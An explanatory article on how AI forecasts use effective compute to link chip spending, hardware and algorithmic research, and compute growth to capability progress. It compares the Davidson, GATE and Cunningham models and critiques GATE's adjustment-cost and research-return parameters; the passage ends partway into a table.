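# Effective compute: how AI forecasts link chip investment and R&D spending to capability progress

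## What effective compute is and how the chain of inputs fits together

Effective compute measures the computing resources used for artificial intelligence, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It equals the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform, multiplied by how many times more efficient current algorithms are than those of a base year. For example, if a result took ten operations with the algorithms of 2020 and takes one with those of 2025, then one operation in 2025 counts as ten, with 2020 as the base year.

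Forecasters use effective compute to link spending to capability. Spending on chips, the price of computation and the size of research budgets all leave records that economists know how to project. AI capabilities five years from now are harder to extrapolate. So a forecaster can project the spending first, convert it into effective compute, and then estimate what capability that much effective compute will bring. Each conversion rests on an assumption, and much of the disagreement between forecasts is about those assumptions.

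### Training, inference and scaling laws

A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions, billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds the network a large body of data, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the network's output. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question. A developer pays for a training run once and can copy the resulting model freely, but each use of the model requires more computation.

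Both are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and people confuse the two. For example, a footnote in *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI, defines FLOP as operations "per second". Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI training, performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²² in a year of continuous running.

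Scaling laws are empirical curves that relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that language models' error in predicting text falls as a power law of training compute, over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always reduces the error by the same proportion. Researchers can use such a curve to express an improvement in algorithms as an equivalent increase in compute. If a new algorithm lowers the error at a fixed compute budget, the old algorithm's curve shows how many times more compute the old algorithm would have needed to reach the same error.

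The exchange rate holds for performance in a narrow sense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses "performance" for hard measures such as error on a test set, and "capabilities" for the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance improves continuously as computation grows, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. A forecast that is right about effective compute can therefore still be wrong about capabilities.

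### The identity for the largest training run

Pilz and colleagues describe the path from money to performance as two nested functions. Hardware price-performance converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into performance. In this general form, a better algorithm can change the second function in any way, such as by helping large training runs but not small ones. Effective compute requires the stronger assumption that a better algorithm has the same effect as multiplying the number of operations by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the run. Some recent measurements cast doubt on this assumption, but most models in this field use it because it reduces the calculation to multiplication.

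The multiplication appears in its plainest form in Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving:

*Effective compute in the largest training run = spending on computation × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency*

Write M for the money, H for hardware efficiency and S for algorithmic efficiency. The units cancel as they should: dollars, times FLOP per dollar, times effective FLOP per FLOP, leaves effective FLOP. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

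log(effective compute) = log M + log H + log S

The growth rates therefore add as well, provided that one measures them in logarithms, for example in orders of magnitude per year.

In a hypothetical year, spending on the largest run triples, hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then rises to 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6 times its starting level. In orders of magnitude, the growth is 0.48 + 0.15 + 0.48, or about 1.1. Percentage increases can't be added this way, since 200%, 40% and 200% sum to 440%, while the actual increase is 1,160%. The logarithms also give each factor's share of the growth, here about 43% each for spending and algorithms and 13% for hardware.

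Davidson uses the sum to estimate how long a given gain in AI capability would take. His best guess is that training AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training AI that can do a fifth of them. At the illustrative pace of 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, the largest training run would grow that much in a little over three and a half years. The identity is true by definition, so it yields no forecast without a theory of how M, H and S will change. They do not change independently, because the same boom funds both chips and the research that improves them.

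### The largest run and the total stock

"Effective compute" can refer to a single training run or to the whole economy, and writers often don't specify which. The identity above applies to the largest training run in the world. The economy's effective compute is how much computation all existing AI chips could do in a year with current algorithms. *GATE* uses separate symbols for the two. C_T is the size of the largest training run, measured as a running total in effective FLOP. Q is the stock of chips, measured in FLOP per year, and multiplying it by algorithmic efficiency S gives the economy's effective FLOP per year.

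The size of the largest training run determines what AI can do, and the stock of chips limits how many copies can run at once, since each copy occupies chips. Davidson's milestones reflect this distinction. AI that could readily "perform" a fifth of cognitive tasks has the skill to do them, while AI that could readily "automate" them must also run in enough copies to replace the people now doing the work.

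The largest training run can grow faster than the world's supply of chips if a developer gives it a larger fraction of them, but that fraction cannot exceed one. In Davidson's simplified calculation, which leaves out automation, the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by about 0.4 once the fraction can no longer rise. Someone who mistakes the early rate for growth in the world's computing supply will badly overestimate later growth.

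A better algorithm increases the effective compute of every chip already in a data centre, while a better chip design affects only chips bought afterwards. Older chips stay in use at their original efficiency until they wear out or their owners retire them.

A model that uses more compute at inference can often solve problems that would otherwise require a larger model. *GATE* accounts for this by multiplying C_T by ι^(1/m), where ι is the factor by which inference compute increases and m is between about one and two. With m = 2, a system trained with 10³⁰ effective FLOP and run with a hundred times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10³¹ and run with the usual amount. This substitution works over a few orders of magnitude at most, even when developers combine several techniques, so training still sets the frontier in *GATE*.

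### Why forecasters wanted one unit, and where it came from

The usual measures of AI progress can't be combined into a single long-run series. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that researchers report progress in accuracy, Elo points and other scores that can't be converted into one another. Equal gains on the same score can differ in difficulty. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder than raising it from 89% to 94%. Benchmarks also become less useful once systems match human performance, which took fifteen years on an early handwriting recognition test and nine months on a 2018 language test. Computing operations, by contrast, are a unit that means the same in any year and has a price.

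Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, counted the operations needed to train successive designs of image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2018 the best design needed 25 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The computation used in the largest training runs had meanwhile grown 300,000-fold, and multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective training compute. Computation contributed about 5.5 orders of magnitude and algorithms about 1.4. Their chart also split the growth in computation into cheaper hardware and greater spending, so it already included the three factors of Davidson's identity. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, and thought the 25-fold figure was likely an underestimate because it leaves out the advances that first made a capability possible.

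The multiple compares the models of 2018 with those of 2012 "scaled up" with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. The researchers first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with an enormous computing budget, but dropped the question because nobody could observe the answer.

Forecasters returned to that question. In her biological anchors report, also from 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using quantities such as the computation of the human brain as guides, and when someone could afford it. Davidson extended her framework. He starts from the amount of computation that would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, if experts of that year had been given two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. This is close to the version that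 Hernandez and Brown gave up. Growth in effective compute since 2020 can be estimated from measurements, but the total that human-level AI requires in 2020 terms is a judgement about something that never happened, and Davidson calls it highly uncertain. His additions to Cotra's framework were largely economic, covering greater spending and AI that speeds up its own development. With the same distribution over training requirements, they moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

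In 2025, *GATE* presented effective compute to economists as "a sufficient statistic for tracking AI capabilities". Taken literally, this means that once effective compute is known, no other fact about the inputs would improve the forecast. But the paper also states that the measure omits the availability and quality of data and reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, so the phrase is better read as a modelling choice than as a finding.

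Anthropic also used the term in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy required a comprehensive assessment of a model if it showed a fourfold rise in "Effective Compute" over the last model to have had one. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no way to convert them into effective compute. Davidson calculates effective compute by multiplying the inputs, whereas Anthropic defined it by results. A K-fold rise meant an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what K times the training compute would have brought. Anthropic described how to measure this as an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric.

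Anthropic has since dropped the trigger. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), mentions effective compute only in the log of past changes. The company now produces risk reports every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable. The same arithmetic still appears in a footnote on what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. A year at double speed would then bring a factor of 81, because doubling the orders of magnitude squares the factor.

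### Three models and the order of the links

Three models put the whole chain, or most of it, into equations.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates how quickly the effective compute of the largest training run grows as people invest in chips, hardware research and algorithmic research. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in research and the wider economy, which speeds up the growth.

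*GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, links investment to effective compute, effective compute to the automation of labour, and automation to economic output, part of which is reinvested. In the model, a planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the present value of people's consumption, and pays extra to expand the stock of chips quickly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a graph in which each arrow links an input to an output. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output that follows from a one per cent change in the input. Some arrows form loops through which gains in algorithmic efficiency lead to further gains, and the strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In the baseline version, if the strengths of these loops add up to more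 than one, progress accelerates even without growth in outside inputs.

The chain begins with chips, since money has to become physical computation before anything else can happen. Hardware research then raises the number of operations that a dollar buys, and algorithmic research raises what each operation is worth. The resulting effective compute determines capability, and capable AI feeds back by earning money for more chips and by doing research itself. The models treat these links in different detail:

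| Link | Davidson | *GATE* | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Spending on computation, and the fraction of it that goes to training | Investment in a stock of chips, with adjustment costs | Compute for training, experiments and inference; fixed at first, growing with output in a later version |
| Hardware research | Research spending raises FLOP per dollar | Research spending raises FLOP per dollar, up to a physical limit | No separate variable |
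| Algorithmic research | Research spending raises algorithmic efficiency | Research spending raises algorithmic efficiency, up to a limit | Researchers, AI systems and experimental compute raise algorithmic efficiency |
| Capability | Share of cognitive tasks that AI could perform or automate | Share of labour tasks that AI automates | A single level of capability, later split into narrow and broad |
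| Feedback | Automation speeds research and economic growth | Higher output pays for more investment | Better AI speeds algorithmic research; in a later version, higher output also pays for compute and data |

Cunningham and colleagues treat computation and algorithms as separate inputs to capability, each with its own elasticity. If only effective compute, the product of the two, mattered, the elasticities would have to be equal, because a one per cent increase in either input would raise the product by the same amount. Their framework can therefore also cover cases where effective compute does not work as a common unit, but it requires more parameters to be estimated. Two of them explained in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, that they took up the subject to forecast capabilities and to learn whether to expect an acceleration.

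Such a forecast needs a measure of capability that people can check against real models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, based on its results on many benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Cunningham and colleagues describe both as common but flawed choices. A modeller who has worked out next year's effective compute must still estimate how much another order of magnitude will raise the index or lengthen the time horizon, because neither is in units of computation.

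## From chip spending to physical compute

### What a dollar buys

*GATE* bases its price of computation on a single chip, Nvidia's H100, which it prices at $30,000 in the body of the paper and $40,000 in the appendix. The chip performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so either price gives roughly 10¹⁸ operations per year for each dollar, which is the model's starting value for H. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

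Making tens of thousands of chips work together also requires spending on fast links between them, cooling, power delivery, electricity, maintenance and staff. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) put the total cost of ownership lower, at $40,000 per H100-equivalent (the performance of one H100, whichever chips supply it) in 2024 and a projected $25,000 in 2025.

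Chips also run below their rated speed. Dean assumes AI companies get 40% of the theoretical maximum. At $50,000 per H100 and 40% utilisation, each dollar spent on a data centre buys about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a year, a quarter of *GATE*'s figure. A billion-dollar site would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year. The largest training run of known size in Epoch AI's overview, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken that site two years.

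### What the stock loses

Purchases add to *GATE*'s stock of chips, Q, and depreciation reduces it:

*change in Q per year = I_q × H − δ × Q*

Here I_q is the spending that turns into chips, and δ is the rate at which the stock wears out. The default δ is 0.3 a year, so half the stock would be gone in 2.3 years if nobody bought new chips.

The 30% depreciation rate comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 graphics processors from 2012 to 2019. On average, the processors lasted 2.8 years before failing. Some of the original units failed much earlier than expected, while their 2017 replacements often lasted beyond three years. *GATE* also cites obsolescence as a reason for fast depreciation, but an outdated chip still performs as many operations as it did when new. H already accounts for the advantage of newer chips, so obsolescence belongs in δ only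 to the extent that owners switch old chips off, for example to free up power.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips when it estimates the world's stock. It reasons that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, and that sales have grown so quickly that older chips make up little of the total. A 30% rate therefore looks high for physical losses, though people disagree about how long AI chips last.

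The second limit on the compute stock in *GATE* is heat. Usable compute is Q / (1 + Q/C_L), where Q is the stock and the limit C_L is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. Almost all of the stock is usable when Q is far below C_L, and half is usable when Q equals C_L. *GATE* derives C_L by assuming that computing could use 1% of the energy the Earth gives off in a year, with chips as efficient as present transistor technology could ever make them.

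The world's stock of AI chips is far below that limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for around 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year. This is eight and a half orders of magnitude below C_L. If the stock grew 3.3-fold every year, it would take another sixteen years to reach C_L. At that pace, it would still take ten years to reach the low end of *GATE*'s range for the limit, which assumes no more energy than the world uses today.

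### The extra cost of growing quickly

The more important brake in *GATE* is the adjustment cost, which raises the price of chips when buyers want many more of them at once. The total bill I_Q is:

*I_Q = Q / (χ a H) × [(1 + a × I_q × H / Q)^χ − 1]*

The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise and the timescale a, in years, sets how soon they start to. The defaults are 4 and 2. The formula is easier to read after two substitutions. Let x be the year's additions as a fraction of the existing stock, and measure cost in units of what the whole stock would cost at the ordinary price, Q/H. Then:

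*cost = [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] / 8*

For very small x this is just x, meaning that slow buyers pay the ordinary price. Faster expansion costs much more:

| Additions in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost, in units of the stock's value | Average price, as a multiple of the ordinary price | Price of the last chip, as a multiple of the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.134 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
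| 50% | 1.875 | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 27 |

The 30% row shows the additions needed to keep the stock from shrinking. Under the defaults, an economy that only replaces its worn-out chips pays more than twice the ordinary price for the replacements. At high rates, spending rises with the fourth power of additions, so doubling them takes close to sixteen times the money.

*GATE* bases the timescale on how long it takes to build a chip factory, or fab. In a sample of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, the time from construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. The exponent has weaker support. The paper uses 2 for ordinary capital and argues that chip production should be harder to expand because it depends on specialised lithography machines, chemicals and packaging. It suggests a range of 3 to 5 for chips but does not estimate the exponent from data.

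One of the paper's examples is also misleading. With an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, it puts adjustment costs at around 70% of the money for someone who invests 100% of the stock's value in a year. The formula gives a loss of 27%, with the other 73% of the money turning into chips.

### The formula against the real build-out

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *GATE*, which uses continuous time, this is a growth rate of ln 3.3, or 1.19 a year. Chips also depreciate at a rate of 0.3 a year, so buyers must add 1.49 times the stock each year to sustain that growth. These additions would cost 1.49 times the stock's value without frictions, but the default frictions raise the cost to 31 times its value, or 21 times the ordinary price per chip.

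The mismatch is just as large when calculated from spending. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year. At $30,000 each, they were worth $200 billion, which is also *GATE*'s default for initial annual spending on compute. With that spending, the formula adds 37% to the stock, or about 7% after depreciation. Doubling the spending would raise the additions to only 52%.

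Some of this gap may come from the 3.3-fold growth rate, which is an average that includes an exceptional year. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 3.3-fold rate is also a trend in sales, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. When sales grow steadily, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so either number is reasonable to use in the formula. At 2.5-fold growth, the cost falls from 31 to 17. Dropping depreciation brings it to 8, still almost nine times the frictionless cost.

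Market prices may already include some of the friction in the formula, which would make the ordinary price of a chip lower than the prices we observe. *GATE* takes H from the price of an H100 during a boom, then adds adjustment costs on top of any scarcity premium in that price. But the premium would have to be enormous to justify the formula. Epoch AI lists about $60 billion of purchases for the last quarter of 2025, when cumulative sales rose from roughly 16 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers paid around $15,000 for each. If that were 21 times the ordinary price, the ordinary price would be about $700, including memory and packaging, which is hard to believe. Chips of a given type also did not get more expensive as purchases grew. In the same data, the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 rose slightly, from 2.30 to 2.33, between the second and fourth quarters of 2025,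 on a scale where an H100 scores about 1.

A more plausible explanation is that the formula wrongly assumes that doubling the stock of AI chips strains the supply chain equally whether the stock is small or large. AI chips began as a tiny share of a very large industry's output. Dean estimates that in 2023 they used at most 3% of the output of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Those lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity, so AI companies could multiply their orders without waiting two years for a new chip factory.

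This cannot go on indefinitely. Dean calculates that if AI chip production doubled every year, it would take up to about 40% of that capacity by 2027. After that, he expects a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to slow production growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. So the default friction is much too high for 2023 to 2025 but may be more accurate when AI takes most of the factories' capacity. A formula with a constant exponent and timescale can't represent this change.

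The adjustment cost also depends heavily on the choice of defaults. At 3.3-fold growth, the lowest-cost settings in *GATE*'s range (an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year) give a cost of 4.8 times the stock's value, while the highest-cost settings give 826 times. Recent history favours the low end. In its guide to the online version of the model, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts and warns that the quantitative ones are unreliable, as the wide range of adjustment costs illustrates.

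### Better algorithms reach every chip

Multiplying the stock by algorithmic efficiency S turns it into effective compute, C. As long as the heat limit is far away, *GATE* gives the change in C as the sum of three terms:

*change in C per year = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + I_q × H × S*

S is a factor in all three terms because C contains it, while H appears only in the last, where it multiplies new spending. Dividing by C gives the growth rate of effective compute, which equals the growth rate of S plus additions as a share of the stock, minus depreciation. If S grows at a rate of 0.7 a year, *GATE*'s opening rate, and the stock triples each year (a rate of 1.1), effective compute grows at a rate of 1.8, or about sixfold a year.

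Suppose that a country has 100 units of compute, loses 30% of its stock each year and buys 50 new units a year. Then suppose that either its algorithms or the chips on sale become twice as good on the first day, with spending unchanged:

| End of year | No improvement | Algorithms twice as efficient | New chips twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 240 | 170 |
| 2 | 134 | 268 | 219 |
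| 3 | 144 | 288 | 253 |

A twofold improvement in algorithms doubles effective compute at once, whereas the same improvement in new chips raises it by 42% in the first year, 63% by the second and 76% by the third. The increase approaches 100% only as the old chips go out of use.

Rapid growth shrinks this advantage, because most of the stock is then new. If the country instead bought 230 units a year, tripling its stock, doubling the efficiency of new chips would raise the first year's total from 300 to 530, a gain of 77%. At the pace of 2025, most of the benefit of a better chip arrives in about a year. If purchases slowed, the benefit would take longer to arrive, and algorithms would become relatively more valuable as a source of quick gains.

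### Spending, chips and training runs in 2026

Spending on AI chips and data centres is still growing quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Capital expenditure by the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centres, has been rising by about 70% a year. Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which would be almost 1% of the world's output and 3% of US GDP. This spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

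If spending grows 70% a year and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, purchases of computing power would grow 2.2-fold a year. Since 2024 they have grown slightly faster, at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown in 2026, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had started shipping but had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales. If the 2.5-fold rate holds, the total sold will reach nearly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

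The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the total. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) translates this into a 17-fold rise in computing power over two years, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

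These figures cover a company's entire compute supply, which it divides between research, training and serving customers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

There are no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, and Epoch AI already had only limited data on such models after early 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore an extrapolation for the period that matters most to current forecasts, and forecasters have to infer the compute used in recent training runs from the size of data centres and budgets.

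A company's chip capacity is no longer a tight bound on the size of a single training run. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done all the computation used to train Grok 4 in about eight days. A company with that capacity could have done a far larger training run, or it could have used the chips for experiments and customers, and outsiders have no direct way to tell which.

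### What could slow the build-out

Each stage of supply has its own delay. Building a new fab takes about two years. When Epoch AI traces chip sales back to the factories, it assumes twelve weeks for making the processor and eight weeks for its memory and packaging. Installing the chips then takes more time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, needed about three months in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on the assumed delay.

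In Dean's forecast, memory and packaging limit growth through 2027 more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips, and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. Suppliers expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024. Dean expected each to double annually after that, but lowered the figure to 1.65-fold because newer designs are harder to make. He multiplied this by a 1.35-fold annual gain in chip efficiency and forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was slightly below Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million.

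Tight supply does raise prices, but by far less than *GATE*'s formula implies. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI suspects that large new orders from OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible.

Electricity could also limit the growth of compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. Dean projected 62 gigawatts by the end of 2027, with 50 in the United States, about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Better chips ease the constraint. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in electrical power. Those rates are 3.3-fold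 and 2.3-fold a year, so each year a watt at the leading sites supports about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. Even so, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolated that the leading machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists energy among the bottlenecks that could plausibly slow AI progress before 2030.

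Money may limit compute growth sooner than electricity does. Cunningham and colleagues name capital and broader economic growth, along with power, as possible constraints on future compute. The leading developers have so far avoided these limits partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's operating chips at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples, hold about 80% within five years. After that, their growth can't exceed the world's. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

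A slowdown of this kind would directly lower capability forecasts if time horizons lengthen in proportion to the growth of compute, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues. With flat spending, the stock of compute would still grow until a year's purchases only replaced what wears out. At *GATE*'s depreciation rate, the stock would stop growing at a little over three years of purchases. This limit rises as chips improve, because the same budget buys more computation.

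## How research spending raises hardware efficiency

The same budget buys more computation each year because companies spend money on designing better chips and better ways to make them. Both Davidson and *GATE* estimate how much this research spending raises hardware efficiency with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, research drives growth, but growth stays steady only if the research effort keeps increasing.

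### The research equation

Write R for annual spending on hardware research. The equation is:

*growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ*

The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when more people work on it at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling spending doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling spending raises the growth rate by only 41%, because rival teams duplicate one another's work.

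The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. A positive φ means that ideas get harder to find. If φ is 0.5, for example, each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by 29% unless spending rises. A negative φ would mean that earlier discoveries make later ones easier. Many economics papers define φ as one minus the φ used here, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable.

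The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. Modellers choose it so that the equation matches the growth rate in the starting year. Algorithmic efficiency follows the same equation with its own parameters.

The long-run rule comes from asking when growth can be steady. If H grows at a constant rate g, the term H^(−φ) shrinks at a rate of φ × g, while R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of spending. Growth stays constant only if these two effects cancel, which gives:

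*long-run growth rate of H = (λ/φ) × growth rate of research spending*

The ratio λ/φ is the returns to research. If H grows faster than its long-run rate, improving chips gets harder more quickly than rising spending can offset, and growth slows towards that rate. If H grows more slowly than its long-run rate, growth speeds up. A higher θ means more productive researchers, who reach any given level of efficiency sooner, but it doesn't change the long-run rate.

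### What GATE's defaults imply

*GATE* starts with hardware efficiency growing at 27.5% a year, research spending of $100 billion, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.0769. The growth rate is continuous, so efficiency rises 32% over a full year and doubles every two and a half years. With these values, the equation gives θ = 0.192.

The $100 billion is a rough total for research spending across the whole semiconductor industry. Intel spent $17.5 billion on research in 2022, the most of any firm the paper lists. *GATE* assumes that the second-largest spender spends half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on through 100 firms. That adds up to about $90 billion, which the paper rounds up to $100 billion.

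With λ at 0.14, extra money has little effect. Doubling research spending multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.14, or 1.10, which raises it from 27.5% to 30.3%. If spending stayed at $200 billion a year for a decade instead of $100 billion, and chips reached no physical limit, they would become 15 times as cost-effective over the decade instead of 12 times. The extra trillion dollars of research would make chips about 25% more cost-effective than they would otherwise have been. That could still be a good investment for an industry that spends a trillion dollars a year on computing.

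Progress also becomes more expensive. Research spending has to rise by 46% each time H doubles to keep H growing at the same rate. If H grows 27.5% a year, the research budget has to grow by about 15% a year.

### Returns of 5.2 or 1.8

*GATE* based its returns to hardware research on Davidson's estimates, but the two models end up with very different values. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson divided the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending, meaning all the money spent up to that date:

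| Period | Growth of cumulative research spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors (GPUs) only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

He chose 5.2 as his median, so each doubling of cumulative research spending leads to roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The estimate assumes that research spending caused all of the improvement. The table shows how much the result depends on the period.

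*GATE* combined Davidson's estimate of 5.2 with λ = 0.4, which comes from a study of how additional developers affected progress on Stockfish, a chess program. Dividing 0.4 by 5.2 gave φ = 0.0769. The paper then multiplied λ by 0.35 to convert a rise in spending into a rise in research labour, which produced the default of 0.14, but it left φ unchanged. The returns per dollar in the model are therefore 0.14/0.0769, or 1.8, about a third of Davidson's estimate.

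Davidson's inputs were already in inflation-adjusted dollars, so 5.2 is a return per dollar. The conversion would make sense if 5.2 measured returns to labour. With λ at 0.14, φ would have to be 0.027 to match 5.2. The paper says users can lower λ to get more conservative results, but it also says φ was derived from Davidson's returns, so the lower value looks like an oversight.

A longer history of chips also supports the higher number. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper split growth into the effective number of researchers and the progress each one produces. It found that keeping up the doublings took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The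 Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier version of the study.

At that rate, an 18-fold fall takes about 42 years, enough time for 21 doublings of chip density. The number of researchers doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of effort supported about five doublings of density. This is close to Davidson's estimate. However, density is a different measure from FLOP per dollar, and he drew on the same study for his spending data. If each doubling of effort had supported 1.8 doublings of density, 21 doublings would have required research effort to grow almost 3,000-fold.

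The 18-fold increase in research effort shows that ideas are getting harder to find, but each doubling of chip density needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. Few industries could have improved a product two-million-fold with that much additional effort, so the increase is weaker evidence that research is stalling than people often suggest.

The error in *GATE* matters little at first. If research spending grows 5% a year and nothing else limits progress, H rises 13-fold in ten years with the default values and 16-fold with the corrected φ. Over twenty years, it rises 130-fold with the defaults and 240-fold with the correction.

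### How quickly research responds to a boom

The gap between the two models is wider if research spending accelerates. Davidson guesses that once governments and companies recognise how valuable advanced AI could be, hardware research spending would grow at about 17% a year, up from 4% or 5%. US defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget grew at 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. Davidson calls his figures for this part of the model "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

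With returns of 5.2, spending growth of 17% a year would eventually make FLOP per dollar grow at 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. With *GATE*'s returns, the long-run rate would be 31%.

Neither rate would arrive soon. Efficiency depends on all the research done so far, and it takes years for a faster-growing annual budget to change that total much. Davidson estimates a delay of more than ten years before FLOP per dollar grows at the new rate, though a sudden jump in spending would shorten it. The delay also depends on λ. The following figures apply the research equation to a 17% boom that starts with H growing at 27.5%, with no physical limit:

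| Assumptions | Growth rate of H after ten years | Long-run growth rate of H |
|---|---|---|
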